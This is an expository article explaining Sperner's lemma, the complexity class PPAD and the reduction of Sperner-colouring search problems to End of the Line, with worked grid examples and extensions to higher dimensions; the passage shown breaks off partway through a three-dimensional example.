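# Sperner's Lemma as a PPAD Problem and Its Use in Placing Equilibrium Problems in PPAD

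## What does it mean to place an equilibrium problem in PPAD?

Sperner's lemma concerns a large triangle divided into small ones that meet only at shared corners or along whole shared sides. The three corners of the large triangle have different colours, each vertex on one of its sides has the colour of one of that side's two ends, and each vertex inside has any of the three colours. Under these conditions, at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours. The lemma has a version in every dimension, and mathematicians use it to prove that certain continuous functions have fixed points, which are points that the function maps to themselves. Economists use fixed points to prove that games and markets have equilibria.

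*On the Complexity of the Parity Argument* (Papadimitriou, 1994) introduced PPAD, a class of search problems in which an argument about paths in a graph guarantees that a solution exists but gives no quick way to find it. Placing an equilibrium problem in PPAD means showing that any method for finding the end of such a path could also be used to find an equilibrium. Proofs usually use Sperner's lemma to connect the two problems.

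### Games and their equilibria

A finite game has two or more players, each with a finite list of pure strategies. The players choose at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's pure strategies, and a strategy profile contains one mixed strategy for each player. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities that the players assign to their pure strategies in it. A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all combinations, of the player's payoff times the combination's probability.

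In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined equilibrium using a relation between strategy profiles. One profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first earns the highest possible expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. A profile that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

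Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting case. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

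Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. Heads then earns the row player q on average, and tails earns 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, the row player does best by always showing heads. The column player then does best by always showing tails, which makes q zero, so no equilibrium has q above 1/2. A symmetric argument rules out q below 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that the row player must also show heads with probability 1/2. When both players toss fair coins, each expects 1/2 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so the definition has to allow randomising.

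Checking an equilibrium is easy. A player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies, so a player who can gain by deviating can gain by switching to a single pure strategy. It is therefore enough to compare each player's current payoff with the payoff from each of their pure strategies.

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no procedure for finding one. It maps each profile to the set of profiles that counter it, then applies Kakutani's theorem, a fixed-point theorem for functions whose values are sets, to show that some profile counters itself. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium in two-player games, but Roughgarden (2017) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that it takes exponentially many steps on the worst games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009),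 in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, reviewed some fifty years of other algorithms and found none known to run in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input.

### Approximate equilibria

With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may be impossible to write down in rational numbers. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) cites Nash's example of a simple three-player poker game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. (Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium.) The standard response is to look instead for an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

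Suppose that in matching pennies the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player shows heads with probability 0.6. The row player's expected payoff is 0.5, and always showing heads would raise it to 0.6. The column player's expected payoff is 0.5 whatever they play. The most either player can gain by changing strategy alone is 0.1, so the profile is a 0.1-approximate equilibrium.

A well-supported approximate equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no player puts any probability on a pure strategy whose expected payoff is more than ε below that of another of the player's strategies. The profile just described meets this condition only when ε is at least 0.2, because the row player shows tails half the time, and tails earns 0.4 while heads earns 0.6. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the difference matters little for questions of complexity. Given an ε-approximate equilibrium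 of an r-player game, one can compute in polynomial time a well-supported one with error √ε · (√ε + 1 + 4(r − 1)u), where u is the largest payoff in the tables. This error is roughly a multiple of √ε, and one can compensate for the increase by starting from a smaller ε.

The input to the computational problem is therefore a game and a whole number A, and the output is an approximate equilibrium with error at most 1/A. Because A is written in binary, k digits can specify an exponentially small error, down to 1/(2^k − 1), and an efficient algorithm would have to achieve it in time polynomial in k.

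### Total search problems

A search problem consists of inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable solutions. The length of a solution must be at most polynomial in the length of the input, and a computer must be able to check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Such a problem is total if every input has at least one solution. Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991), in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity*, studied the class of all total search problems, TFNP. Factoring whole numbers is in TFNP, and so is finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, rounding its probabilities to a fine enough grid gives an approximate equilibrium with a short description, and a computer can check it by comparing the payoffs of each player's pure strategies. Guaranteed existence is not enough to place a problem in TFNP. A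 shortest tour through a set of cities always exists, but Goldberg observes that there is no obvious efficient way to check that a given tour is the shortest.

To compare two total problems, A and B, one uses a reduction from A to B, which is a pair of polynomial-time maps, f and g. The map f turns each input x of A into an input f(x) of B, and g turns any solution of f(x) into a solution of x. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, which applies f, runs the algorithm for B, and then applies g.

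Computer scientists usually argue that a search problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, which means reducing a problem such as satisfiability to it. In satisfiability, the input is a logical formula, and the task is to find true-or-false values for its variables that make the formula true, or to answer "no" if there are none. Megiddo and Papadimitriou pointed out that NP-hardness would have a very surprising consequence for a total problem.

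Suppose that a polynomial-time function f turns formulas into games, and a polynomial-time function g turns any equilibrium of the resulting game into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "no". If a formula is unsatisfiable, its game still has an equilibrium, because every game does, and g must return "no" on it. That equilibrium is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, because anyone can compute the game from the formula, check the equilibrium and run g, all in polynomial time. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP. Goldberg writes that complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP. The argument uses only the facts that a solution always exists and is easy to check, so it applies to every problem in TFNP.

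Equilibrium problems can be NP-complete when a solution is not guaranteed to exist. For example, a game may have no equilibrium that gives a player at least a given payoff, and finding such an equilibrium is NP-complete.

TFNP has no known complete problem, meaning a problem in TFNP to which all the others reduce, so finding equilibria has not been shown to be as hard as everything in TFNP. Papadimitriou attributed the lack of a complete problem to the definition of TFNP, which requires every input to have a solution. Given a program that checks solutions, no algorithm can tell in general whether that requirement is met. He therefore grouped total problems by the type of argument that proves a solution exists, and defined for each type a generic problem whose inputs always have solutions. For PPAD, that problem is End of the Line.

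### End of the Line

An input to End of the Line is a pair of Boolean circuits, S and P. Each is a network of logic gates that takes a string of n bits and returns a string of n bits. The strings are the nodes of a directed graph, so there are 2^n nodes. S proposes a successor for each node and P proposes a predecessor, and the graph has an edge from x to y only when the two circuits agree, that is, when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node therefore has at most one edge in and at most one edge out, and the graph falls apart into paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The circuits must also satisfy P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ ≠ S(0ⁿ), where 0ⁿ is the string of n zeros. This makes 0ⁿ a node with no edge coming in, the known source. In the formulation of Daskalakis and colleagues, the task is to find a string x such that

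- P(S(x)) ≠ x, which means that no edge leaves x, or
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ, which means that no edge enters x and x is not the known source.

Here is a graph on the eight strings of three bits, with one path from 000, one separate path and one cycle:

```
000 → 011 → 101
110 → 010
001 → 100 → 111 → back to 001
```

Where a node has no successor or no predecessor, let the circuit return the node itself. The two tests then come out as follows.

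| x | S(x) | P(x) | P(S(x)) | S(P(x)) | Valid answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 011 | 000 | 000 | 011 | no, the known source |
| 011 | 101 | 000 | 011 | 011 | no |
| 101 | 101 | 011 | **011** | 101 | yes, a sink |
| 110 | 010 | 110 | 110 | **010** | yes, another source |
| 010 | 010 | 110 | **110** | 010 | yes, a sink |
| 001 | 100 | 111 | 001 | 001 | no |
| 100 | 111 | 001 | 100 | 100 | no |
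| 111 | 001 | 100 | 111 | 111 | no |

The valid answers are 101, 110 and 010. Only the first lies on the path from 000, but any of them will do.

Every input has an answer. A walk that starts at 0ⁿ and follows the edges cannot return to 0ⁿ, which has no incoming edge, or to a later node, which would then have two incoming edges when only one is allowed. There are finitely many nodes, so the walk must end at a sink. If S and P disagree at the first step, 0ⁿ has no outgoing edge and is itself a valid answer. The problem needs no promise that the circuits describe a sensible graph, because a disagreement between them just means a missing edge.

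Each step of the walk takes one evaluation of S and one of P, which is quick, but the walk can have too many steps to finish. With n = 100, the circuits may fit on a few pages, yet the graph has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ nodes. If most of them lie on the path from 0ⁿ, a computer that takes a billion steps a second needs tens of trillions of years to reach the end. Checking the strings one at a time can be just as slow.

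Papadimitriou illustrates the same difficulty with an everyday example, based on an undirected version of the argument. In the example, everyone remembers every game of chess they have ever played, and you have played an odd number and want to find someone else who has. Such a person exists because every game adds one to the tallies of two people, so the sum of all tallies is even. To find one, all players first pair off their past games. You then visit your last opponent, and if that person's tally is even, you ask which game they paired with yours and visit their opponent in that game, and so on. Each visit is short, but the chain of visits may run through all the games of chess ever played.

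None of this proves that End of the Line is hard. The circuits are part of the input, and a cleverer algorithm might exploit their structure. If P = NP, a fast algorithm exists. The freedom to return any end also matters. Papadimitriou showed that finding the end of the particular path that starts at 0ⁿ is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Even just requiring a sink rather than a source seems to lead to a larger class, PPADS.

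### Membership and hardness

PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End of the Line. Papadimitriou originally defined it using a polynomial-time machine that returns the two neighbours of a node. Later authors use two circuits instead, but both definitions describe the same class.

A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to End of the Line, PPAD-hard if End of the Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Membership puts an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, since the problem is then no harder than End of the Line. It is not evidence that the problem is hard, because every total problem solvable in polynomial time is also in PPAD. For such a problem, the map g can ignore the end of the line and solve the original input directly. Evidence of hardness has to come from a proof of PPAD-hardness, which Daskalakis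 and colleagues gave for three-player games using a separate and much longer construction.

Proving that a problem is in PPAD also proves that it always has a solution. The function f turns each input x into an instance of End of the Line, which always has a solution, and g turns that solution into a solution of x. Goldberg remarks that any proof that places approximate Nash equilibrium in PPAD therefore contains a proof of Nash's theorem for approximate equilibria. The exact theorem follows by taking a sequence of approximate equilibria with ε tending to 0. Because the space of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, some subsequence converges, and its limit is an exact equilibrium.

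The reduction from approximate Nash equilibrium to End of the Line has three steps. First, the payoffs of a game define a continuous function on strategy profiles whose fixed points are the equilibria, and any profile that this function moves very slightly is an approximate equilibrium. Second, the space of profiles is divided into a fine enough triangulation, and each vertex is coloured by the direction in which the function moves it. A panchromatic simplex, a small cell whose vertices carry all the colours, then contains an approximate equilibrium. Third, cells that carry a suitable smaller set of colours form directed paths, along which small circuits can compute the next and previous cells. Every end of a path other than the known source leads to a panchromatic simplex.

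## Why is finding a three-coloured triangle a problem in PPAD?

Emanuel Sperner published his lemma in 1928. *Around Sperner's lemma* (2014) describes the subject of his paper as the invariance of dimension and of domains. The proof that matters for PPAD finds a three-coloured triangle by walking from one small triangle to the next. According to *The lemmas of Alexander and Sperner* (2019), D. I. A. Cohen published a proof of this kind in 1967, and the mathematician A. W. Tucker welcomed it as an "algorithmic proof".

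Let the bottom-left corner of the large triangle have colour 0, the bottom-right corner colour 1 and the top corner colour 2. Each vertex on the bottom side then has colour 0 or 1, each vertex on the left side has colour 0 or 2, and each vertex on the right side has colour 1 or 2. Sperner's lemma guarantees that the number of three-coloured triangles is odd, and therefore that there is at least one.

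### The walk

Su (1999), in *Rental Harmony*, pictures the large triangle as a house whose rooms are the small triangles. A door is a side of a small triangle that has colour 0 at one end and colour 1 at the other. The number of doors in a room depends only on the colours of its three vertices:

- A room with all three colours has exactly one door, the side between its 0 and its 1.
- A room with only the colours 0 and 1 has exactly two doors. One of the colours appears once, and both sides that meet at that vertex are doors.
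- A room without a 0 or without a 1 has no doors.

The walk enters the triangulation through an edge on the bottom side whose ends are coloured 0 and 1. Such an edge exists because the colours along that side start at 0 and finish at 1, so they change an odd number of times. If the triangle the walk enters has another 0-1 edge, the walk leaves through it, and it continues in this way until it reaches a triangle with no other 0-1 edge. That triangle has exactly one 0-1 edge, so it has all three colours.

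The walk cannot enter a room twice, for much the same reason that a walk in End of the Line cannot return to an earlier node. The first room it re-entered would need a third door, because the walk would already have used one door to enter and another to leave. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must stop in a three-coloured room or leave the house through another door on the bottom side.

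### A grid with ten points

Each point of a small triangular grid has three whole-number coordinates (a, b, c) that add up to 3. The corners (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3) have colours 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A point lies on a side of the large triangle when one of its coordinates is zero, so Sperner's condition is that a point can have colour 0 only if a > 0, colour 1 only if b > 0 and colour 2 only if c > 0. Here is one legal colouring, with the coordinates on the right.

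```
      2                        (0,0,3)
     2 2                   (1,0,2) (0,1,2)
    0 0 1              (2,0,1) (1,1,1) (0,2,1)
   0 0 1 1         (3,0,0) (2,1,0) (1,2,0) (0,3,0)
```

The bottom row has a single door, between (2,1,0) and (1,2,0). The walk from there goes through three of the nine rooms.

| Vertices of the room | Colours | Walk enters between | Walk leaves between |
|---|---|---|---|
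| (2,1,0), (1,2,0), (1,1,1) | 0, 1, 0 | (2,1,0) and (1,2,0) | (1,2,0) and (1,1,1) |
| (1,1,1), (1,2,0), (0,2,1) | 0, 1, 1 | (1,2,0) and (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) and (0,2,1) |
| (1,1,1), (0,2,1), (0,1,2) | 0, 1, 2 | (1,1,1) and (0,2,1) | no other door |

The last room is the only one in the grid with all three colours.

Now swap the colours of (2,1,0) and (1,2,0). The new colouring is still legal, but the bottom row has three doors.

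```
      2
     2 2
    0 0 1
   0 1 0 1
```

A walk that enters through the left-hand door goes round the point (2,1,0), passing through three rooms, and leaves through the middle door. A walk that enters through the right-hand door passes through two rooms and stops in the same three-coloured triangle as before.

The lemma's proof allows for this possibility. The bottom side has an odd number of doors, and any walk that leaves the house uses two of them, so an odd number of doors must lead to three-coloured rooms. Any other three-coloured room is joined to another by a walk that stays inside the house. These other rooms therefore come in pairs, so the total number of three-coloured rooms is odd. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) uses the same kind of parity count in a computer-checked proof of a closely related theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf.

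### Leaving only one door to the outside

The extra doors are a problem for a reduction to End of the Line, in which every end of a path except the known source counts as an answer. If the nodes of the graph are the small triangles and the edges pass through the doors, then a node with only one edge is either a three-coloured triangle or a triangle with a door on the boundary, as *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* (2019) explains. In the colouring with three doors, the triangle where the first walk comes out would be an end of a path. An algorithm for End of the Line could return that triangle, which is not a solution because its vertices have only two colours.

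Papadimitriou removes the extra doors by adding triangles outside the bottom side. In Goldberg's version, these triangles fan out from the corner with colour 1. The vertices along the bottom side are p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, ordered from the corner with colour 0 to the corner with colour 1. Curves below the side join pₙ to each of p₀, p₁, …, pₙ₋₂, creating n − 1 outer triangles, each with vertices pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁ and pₙ. Their curved sides do not affect the argument, which depends only on which triangles share which sides.

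The vertices of the outer triangles all lie on the original bottom side, so they have only colours 0 and 1, and no outer triangle has all three colours. The original bottom side is now inside the enlarged figure, whose lower boundary is the single curve from p₀ to pₙ. This curve is a door because its ends have colours 0 and 1. The left and right sides of the large triangle contain no doors, since one lacks colour 1 and the other lacks colour 0. The curve is therefore the only door that leads outside.

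A walk that enters through this door cannot leave the figure, because it would have to go back through the same door and so re-enter the first room. It must therefore stop in a three-coloured triangle, which is one of the original small triangles.

The ten-point grid has two outer triangles. With the original colouring, the walk crosses both and then enters the grid between (2,1,0) and (1,2,0), as before. With the three-door colouring, the outer triangles join the two separate walks into one. This walk crosses one outer triangle, goes round (2,1,0) and comes down through the middle door into the other outer triangle, then goes back up through the right-hand door and reaches the three-coloured triangle.

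Farina's *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* gets a single outside door another way, by surrounding a square grid with a border of extra points whose colours are fixed in advance. The border creates no new three-coloured triangles, and the only door on its outer edge is at one corner.

### The search problem 2D-SPERNER

Nobody needs a clever method to find a three-coloured triangle among nine. The problem becomes interesting when the grid is far too large to search, and so too large to write down. An input to Papadimitriou's problem 2D-SPERNER has two parts:

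- a whole number n, written in binary, and
- a polynomial-time algorithm M that takes a point (a, b, c) with a + b + c = n and returns its colour.

The task is to find a small triangle whose vertices have all three colours. The grid has n² small triangles. If n has 100 binary digits, it fits on a line or two, but the grid has at least 2¹⁹⁸ small triangles, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Checking an answer takes only three runs of M.

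Chen and Deng (2006) proved that 2D-SPERNER is PPAD-complete in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem*, using a slightly different form of the problem. They take n to be a power of two and drop one coordinate, which makes the large triangle right-angled without changing which points are neighbours. Goldberg replaces the algorithm with a Boolean circuit, which matches the circuits in End of the Line.

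The definition still has a gap, because Sperner's lemma applies only to legal colourings and an arbitrary algorithm M might produce an illegal one. For example, an algorithm that always returns 0 gives a grid with no three-coloured triangle. Restricting the inputs to algorithms with legal colourings would make legality a promise, and checking it point by point would mean running M on all 3n boundary points.

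Papadimitriou avoids the promise by building the condition into the algorithm. Before M returns a colour, a subroutine checks it and replaces any illegal colour with a standard legal one, such as the smallest colour whose coordinate is positive. The subroutine needs only the coordinates of the current point, so it adds almost nothing to the running time, and it leaves legal colourings unchanged.

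If the algorithm always returns 0, this rule leaves colour 0 wherever a > 0. On the right side of the large triangle, where a = 0, it gives every point colour 1 except the top corner, which gets colour 2 because b is also 0. The small triangle at the top then has all three colours. Every input to 2D-SPERNER therefore has a solution.

### From the colouring to two circuits

The reduction has to turn n and M into circuits S and P for End of the Line. Given any one triangle, S computes the next triangle on the walk and P computes the previous one. The reduction must construct these circuits without drawing the grid or tracing the walk, because either might take exponentially long.

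**Nodes.** Each node is a small triangle of the grid or one of the n − 1 outer triangles. A string of bits can record a grid triangle by the coordinates of one vertex and a bit for whether it points up or down. For an outer triangle, it is enough to record the number i of its vertex pᵢ. The length of these strings grows only with the number of digits of n. The encoding reserves the string of all zeros for the outermost triangle, whose vertices are p₀, p₁ and pₙ. Some strings may encode no triangle, and both circuits return such strings unchanged, so they are not ends of any path. (The construction assumes that n is at least 2. When n = 1, the large triangle is itself the answer.)

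An edge joins two triangles that share a door. It points in the direction a person would cross the door with colour 0 on the left and colour 1 on the right. The walk in the ten-point grid follows this rule. It comes up through the bottom door with (2,1,0), which has colour 0, on its left, and it keeps colour 0 on its left at every later door.

We apply the rule by reading the colours of a triangle's vertices counterclockwise. A side that goes from 0 to 1 is an entrance, and a side that goes from 1 to 0 is an exit. Up to the choice of starting vertex, a triangle with at least one door has one of four colour patterns.

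| Colours, read counterclockwise | Entrances | Exits | Place on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | middle |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | middle |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | end (a sink) |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | start (a source) |

The outermost triangle is an exception to the last column. It has one of the two-colour patterns, but its entrance leads outside the figure, so it is a source. No triangle has two entrances or two exits, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes, as End of the Line requires.

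The circuit for S decodes the triangle, finds the colours of its three vertices and checks for an exit. If there is one, S returns the triangle on the other side of it. Otherwise, S returns the input. P does the same with entrances, but also returns the input when the entrance leads outside.

Finding the neighbouring triangle takes simple arithmetic. A grid triangle shares two vertices with each neighbour, and a fixed rule gives the neighbour's third vertex. An outer triangle with vertices pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁ and pₙ borders the grid triangle above the side pᵢpᵢ₊₁. Its curved sides border the previous and next outer triangles, except for the outermost curve. The last outer triangle has one curved side and borders the grid on the other two. Each circuit needs just three copies of the colouring circuit and this arithmetic, so its size is polynomial in the length of the input.

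S and P are always consistent. Suppose that S maps triangle x to triangle y through a door. Someone who crosses that door from x to y has colour 0 on the left, which is the test used in P to find an entrance to y. P therefore maps y back to x. Here are the values of S and P for the original ten-point colouring, with letters in place of strings and A as the known source.

| Node | Vertices, counterclockwise | Colours | P | S |
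|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3,0,0), (0,3,0), (2,1,0) | 0, 1, 0 | A | B |
| B | (2,1,0), (0,3,0), (1,2,0) | 0, 1, 1 | A | C |
| C | (2,1,0), (1,2,0), (1,1,1) | 0, 1, 0 | B | D |
| D | (1,1,1), (1,2,0), (0,2,1) | 0, 1, 1 | C | E |
| E | (1,1,1), (0,2,1), (0,1,2) | 0, 1, 2 | D | E |

A and B are the outer triangles. The other six grid triangles have no doors, and S and P return them unchanged. The only valid answer is E, because P(S(E)) = D.

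### What the directions add

Without the directions, the same construction would still give a graph of paths with a known end, and the task would still be to find another end. This would place 2D-SPERNER in PPA, which Papadimitriou defined with undirected graphs. PPA contains PPAD and may be larger.

He illustrates the difference with a problem about Hamilton cycles, which are closed tours that visit every node of a graph exactly once. If every node has three neighbours and one Hamilton cycle is known, a path of small changes leads to another. Someone in the middle of that path cannot tell which direction leads away from the known cycle, whereas in a Sperner colouring the colours of a single triangle are enough to determine the direction.

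Colour 0 can be on the left or the right, as long as the choice is the same throughout. Papadimitriou's introduction puts it on the right and Goldberg puts it on the left, but reflecting the large triangle turns one convention into the other. The rule requires left and right to have a consistent meaning over the whole surface, as they do in the plane but not on a Möbius strip.

### Ends that the walk never reaches

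The reduction also has to work for ends that are nowhere near the walk from the known source. The following colouring has such ends.

```
      2
     0 1
    0 2 1
   0 0 1 1
```

The walk crosses the two outer triangles, goes up through the door in the bottom row and ends in the triangle just above it, which has vertices (2,1,0), (1,2,0) and (1,1,1). The other two triangles with all three colours are the one at the top of the grid and the downward-pointing one directly below it. They share the door between (1,0,2) and (0,1,2), so they form a separate path of two nodes. The lower triangle is its source, with colours 0, 2, 1 counterclockwise, and the top triangle is its sink, with colours 0, 1, 2 counterclockwise.

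All three are correct answers to 2D-SPERNER, and the same holds for every colouring. A triangle with only the colours 0 and 1 has both an entrance and an exit, so it can be an end of a path only if one of these doors leads outside. The only door to the outside belongs to the known source. Every other end has exactly one door, so it has all three colours. The map g that turns an end of a path into a solution of 2D-SPERNER decodes the string and returns the triangle's three vertices. This completes the two-dimensional case of Papadimitriou's theorem that the Sperner problems are in PPAD.

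The directions also show that triangles with colours 0, 1, 2 counterclockwise outnumber those with colours 0, 2, 1 by exactly one, because each path has one source and one sink, and the known source is the only end without three colours. The colouring above has two triangles of the first kind and one of the second. Finding a triangle with colours 0, 1, 2 counterclockwise means finding a sink, which shows that this version of the problem is in PPADS but does not show that it is in PPAD.

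The reduction finds a three-coloured triangle, but not necessarily the one that the walk from the outside door reaches. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015) proves that finding that triangle is PSPACE-complete, and so as hard as finding the end of the path from 0ⁿ in End of the Line.

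## Does the argument survive in higher dimensions?

A strategy profile in matching pennies is a pair of probabilities, so it is a point in a square. Larger games need more dimensions. If two players have 50 pure strategies each, a mixed strategy has 49 probabilities that can vary freely, so a profile is a point in 98-dimensional space.

Sperner's lemma still holds in higher dimensions. A d-dimensional simplex has d + 1 corners, coloured 0 to d, and a vertex on one of its faces may take only the colours of that face's corners. Under this condition, every triangulation contains a panchromatic simplex. The reduction to End of the Line also requires a triangulation whose simplices have short names and easily computed neighbours, a single known starting point, and a way to orient the path using the colours of one simplex.

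### A cube that imitates a tetrahedron

Triangulation is already harder in three dimensions. Three cuts parallel to the sides of an equilateral triangle can divide it into four smaller equilateral triangles. The corresponding cuts in a regular tetrahedron give four smaller regular tetrahedra at the corners but leave an octahedron in the middle. Papadimitriou believed that no division of a regular tetrahedron into eight identical regular tetrahedra exists, and invited the reader to try to find one.

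He considered several ways round this. Cutting the octahedron into eight tetrahedra that meet at its centre gives 12 pieces in all, and repeating this k times gives 12ᵏ. The vertices are easy to encode, but the geometry would have made his proof of hardness extremely messy. He could also have let the colouring algorithm describe the triangulation, but that would have made the problem needlessly complicated.

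His answer was to use a cube. The points of the grid have coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃), each a whole number from 0 to n, and the colours are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same rules work in d dimensions with colours 0 to d:

- A point with xᵢ = 0 cannot have colour i.
- A point with xᵢ = n for at least one i cannot have colour 0.

The two rules determine the colours of the four principal corners, which Papadimitriou also lists: (0,0,0) has colour 0, (n,0,0) has colour 1, (0,n,0) has colour 2 and (0,0,n) has colour 3. These correspond to the tetrahedron's corners. The three faces of the cube that meet at (0,0,0) correspond to the three faces of the tetrahedron that meet at corner 0, and the cube's other three faces together correspond to the fourth. Pulling the principal corners outwards turns the cube into the tetrahedron. Every point has at least one legal colour, since colour i is legal if xᵢ = n, and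 colour 0 is legal if no coordinate equals n.

In Papadimitriou's problem 3D SPERNER, the input is n and an algorithm that computes a legal colour for each point. The task is to find a small cube whose corners include all four colours. Any small cube that contains a panchromatic simplex is a solution.

### Naming the simplices and finding their neighbours

Goldberg notes that a three-dimensional version needs only a way to divide a cube into simplices, which can then be applied to every small cube. Papadimitriou mentions a well-known division into five tetrahedra, but neighbouring cubes must then be mirror images of each other for their faces to match. The standard triangulation uses six tetrahedra and has the same pattern in every cube. It is often named after Harold Kuhn, who used it in 1960, although *Cubes and cubical chains and cochains in combinatorial topology* (2020) credits its discovery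 to Hans Freudenthal.

To build one simplex in a k-dimensional cube, start at the corner with the smallest coordinates, the base point. Then add 1 to each coordinate in turn, in any order, until you reach the opposite corner. The k + 1 points on this route, v₀, v₁, …, vₖ, are the vertices of the simplex. With base point (0,0,0) and ordering (2,1,3), for example, the vertices are (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1).

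There is one simplex for each ordering, so each cube contains k! simplices. Deng, Qi and Saberi (2009) point out in *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that the ordering of a simplex ranks the coordinates of its interior points. The simplices therefore fill the cube without overlapping. For example, a point of the unit cube lies inside the simplex with ordering (2,1,3) exactly when 1 > x₂ > x₁ > x₃ > 0.

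A single 98-dimensional cube contains 98! simplices, or about 9 × 10¹⁵³. Each still has a short name, made up of a base point and a list of 98 numbers. At seven bits per number, the list takes 686 bits.

Removing one vertex from a simplex leaves a facet that at most one other simplex shares. A simple rule gives the name of that other simplex, where π₁, …, πₖ are the entries of the ordering.

| Vertex to replace | Change to the ordering | Change to the base point |
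|---|---|---|
| v₀ | move π₁ to the end | add 1 to coordinate π₁ |
| vᵢ, with 0 < i < k | swap πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ | none |
| vₖ | move πₖ to the front | subtract 1 from coordinate πₖ |

In the example tetrahedron, replacing (1,1,0) changes the ordering to (2,3,1) and gives the new vertex (0,1,1). Replacing (0,0,0) moves the base point to (0,1,0), changes the ordering to (1,3,2), and gives the new vertex (1,2,1). If the new vertex would fall outside the grid, the facet is on the boundary and has no simplex on its other side. Only the first and last rows of the table can lead out of the grid, because the swaps in the other rows stay within the same small cube.

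The proof also requires that the standard triangulation of the cube restrict to the standard triangulation of any face where some of the coordinates are 0. *A Topological Characterization of Modulo-p Arguments and Implications for Necklace Splitting* (2020) states this property explicitly.

The same construction also triangulates a tetrahedron, though not a regular one. The inequalities n ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_d ≥ 0 define one large simplex, and each other ordering of the coordinates defines another. Deng and colleagues proved that every small simplex lies inside one of these large ones, a property that *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024) also uses. If two coordinates differ at the base point, they differ by at least 1, so adding 1 to each once cannot reverse their order. If they are equal there, the one that increases first is never the smaller. The small simplices therefore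 triangulate each large simplex, which contains nᵈ of them.

### The starting point comes from one dimension lower

In two dimensions, a fan of outer triangles joined the doors on the bottom side into one path. In higher dimensions, the bottom face can have many scattered doors, and finding even one is itself a Sperner problem. Papadimitriou deals with this by induction on the dimension. He describes the graph in three dimensions and omits the general case, which works as follows.

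Let Fₖ be the set of grid points whose coordinates after the k-th are all 0. F₀ is the corner where every coordinate is 0, F₁ is an edge of the cube, F₂ is a square, and F_d is the whole cube. Only the colours 0 to k are legal on Fₖ, and it has the same boundary rules as a k-dimensional cube.

A door of a k-dimensional simplex in Fₖ is a facet whose k vertices have the colours 0 to k − 1, one each. As in the plane, the number of doors depends only on the colours:

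- If the simplex has all the colours 0 to k, the only door is the facet opposite the vertex with colour k.
- If it has exactly the colours 0 to k − 1, one colour appears twice, and removing either of the two vertices with that colour leaves a door.
- If it lacks any of the colours 0 to k − 1, it has no doors.

A door on the boundary of Fₖ can lie only in the face with xₖ = 0, which is Fₖ₋₁. This is because a door needs every colour from 0 to k − 1, but the boundary rules exclude colour 0 from any face with xᵢ = n and colour i from any face with xᵢ = 0. A door in Fₖ₋₁ is a panchromatic simplex of the (k − 1)-dimensional problem.

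The graph for End of the Line combines all the dimensions. Its nodes are the corner F₀ and, for each k from 1 to d, every k-dimensional simplex in Fₖ that has at least the colours 0 to k − 1. An edge joins any two k-dimensional simplices in Fₖ that share a door. An edge also joins each panchromatic simplex in Fₖ₋₁ to the one k-dimensional simplex in Fₖ that has it as a facet.

A node with two doors has two edges. A panchromatic simplex in a lower-dimensional face also has two edges: one through its door and one leading up a dimension. The corner F₀ has only the edge leading up, and a panchromatic simplex of the whole cube has only the edge through its door. The endpoints of the paths are therefore the corner, which is the known source, and the solutions.

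The smallest three-dimensional example is a single cube, with n = 1. Writing 110 for (1,1,0), let the eight corners have these colours:

| Corner | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colour** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The path from the corner 000 passes through an edge, two triangles and three tetrahedra.

| Ordering | Vertices | Colours | Next step |
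|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0 | up to the edge |
| (1) | 000, 100 | 0, 1 | up to the square |
| (1,2) | 000, 100, 110 | 0, 1, 1 | replace 100 |
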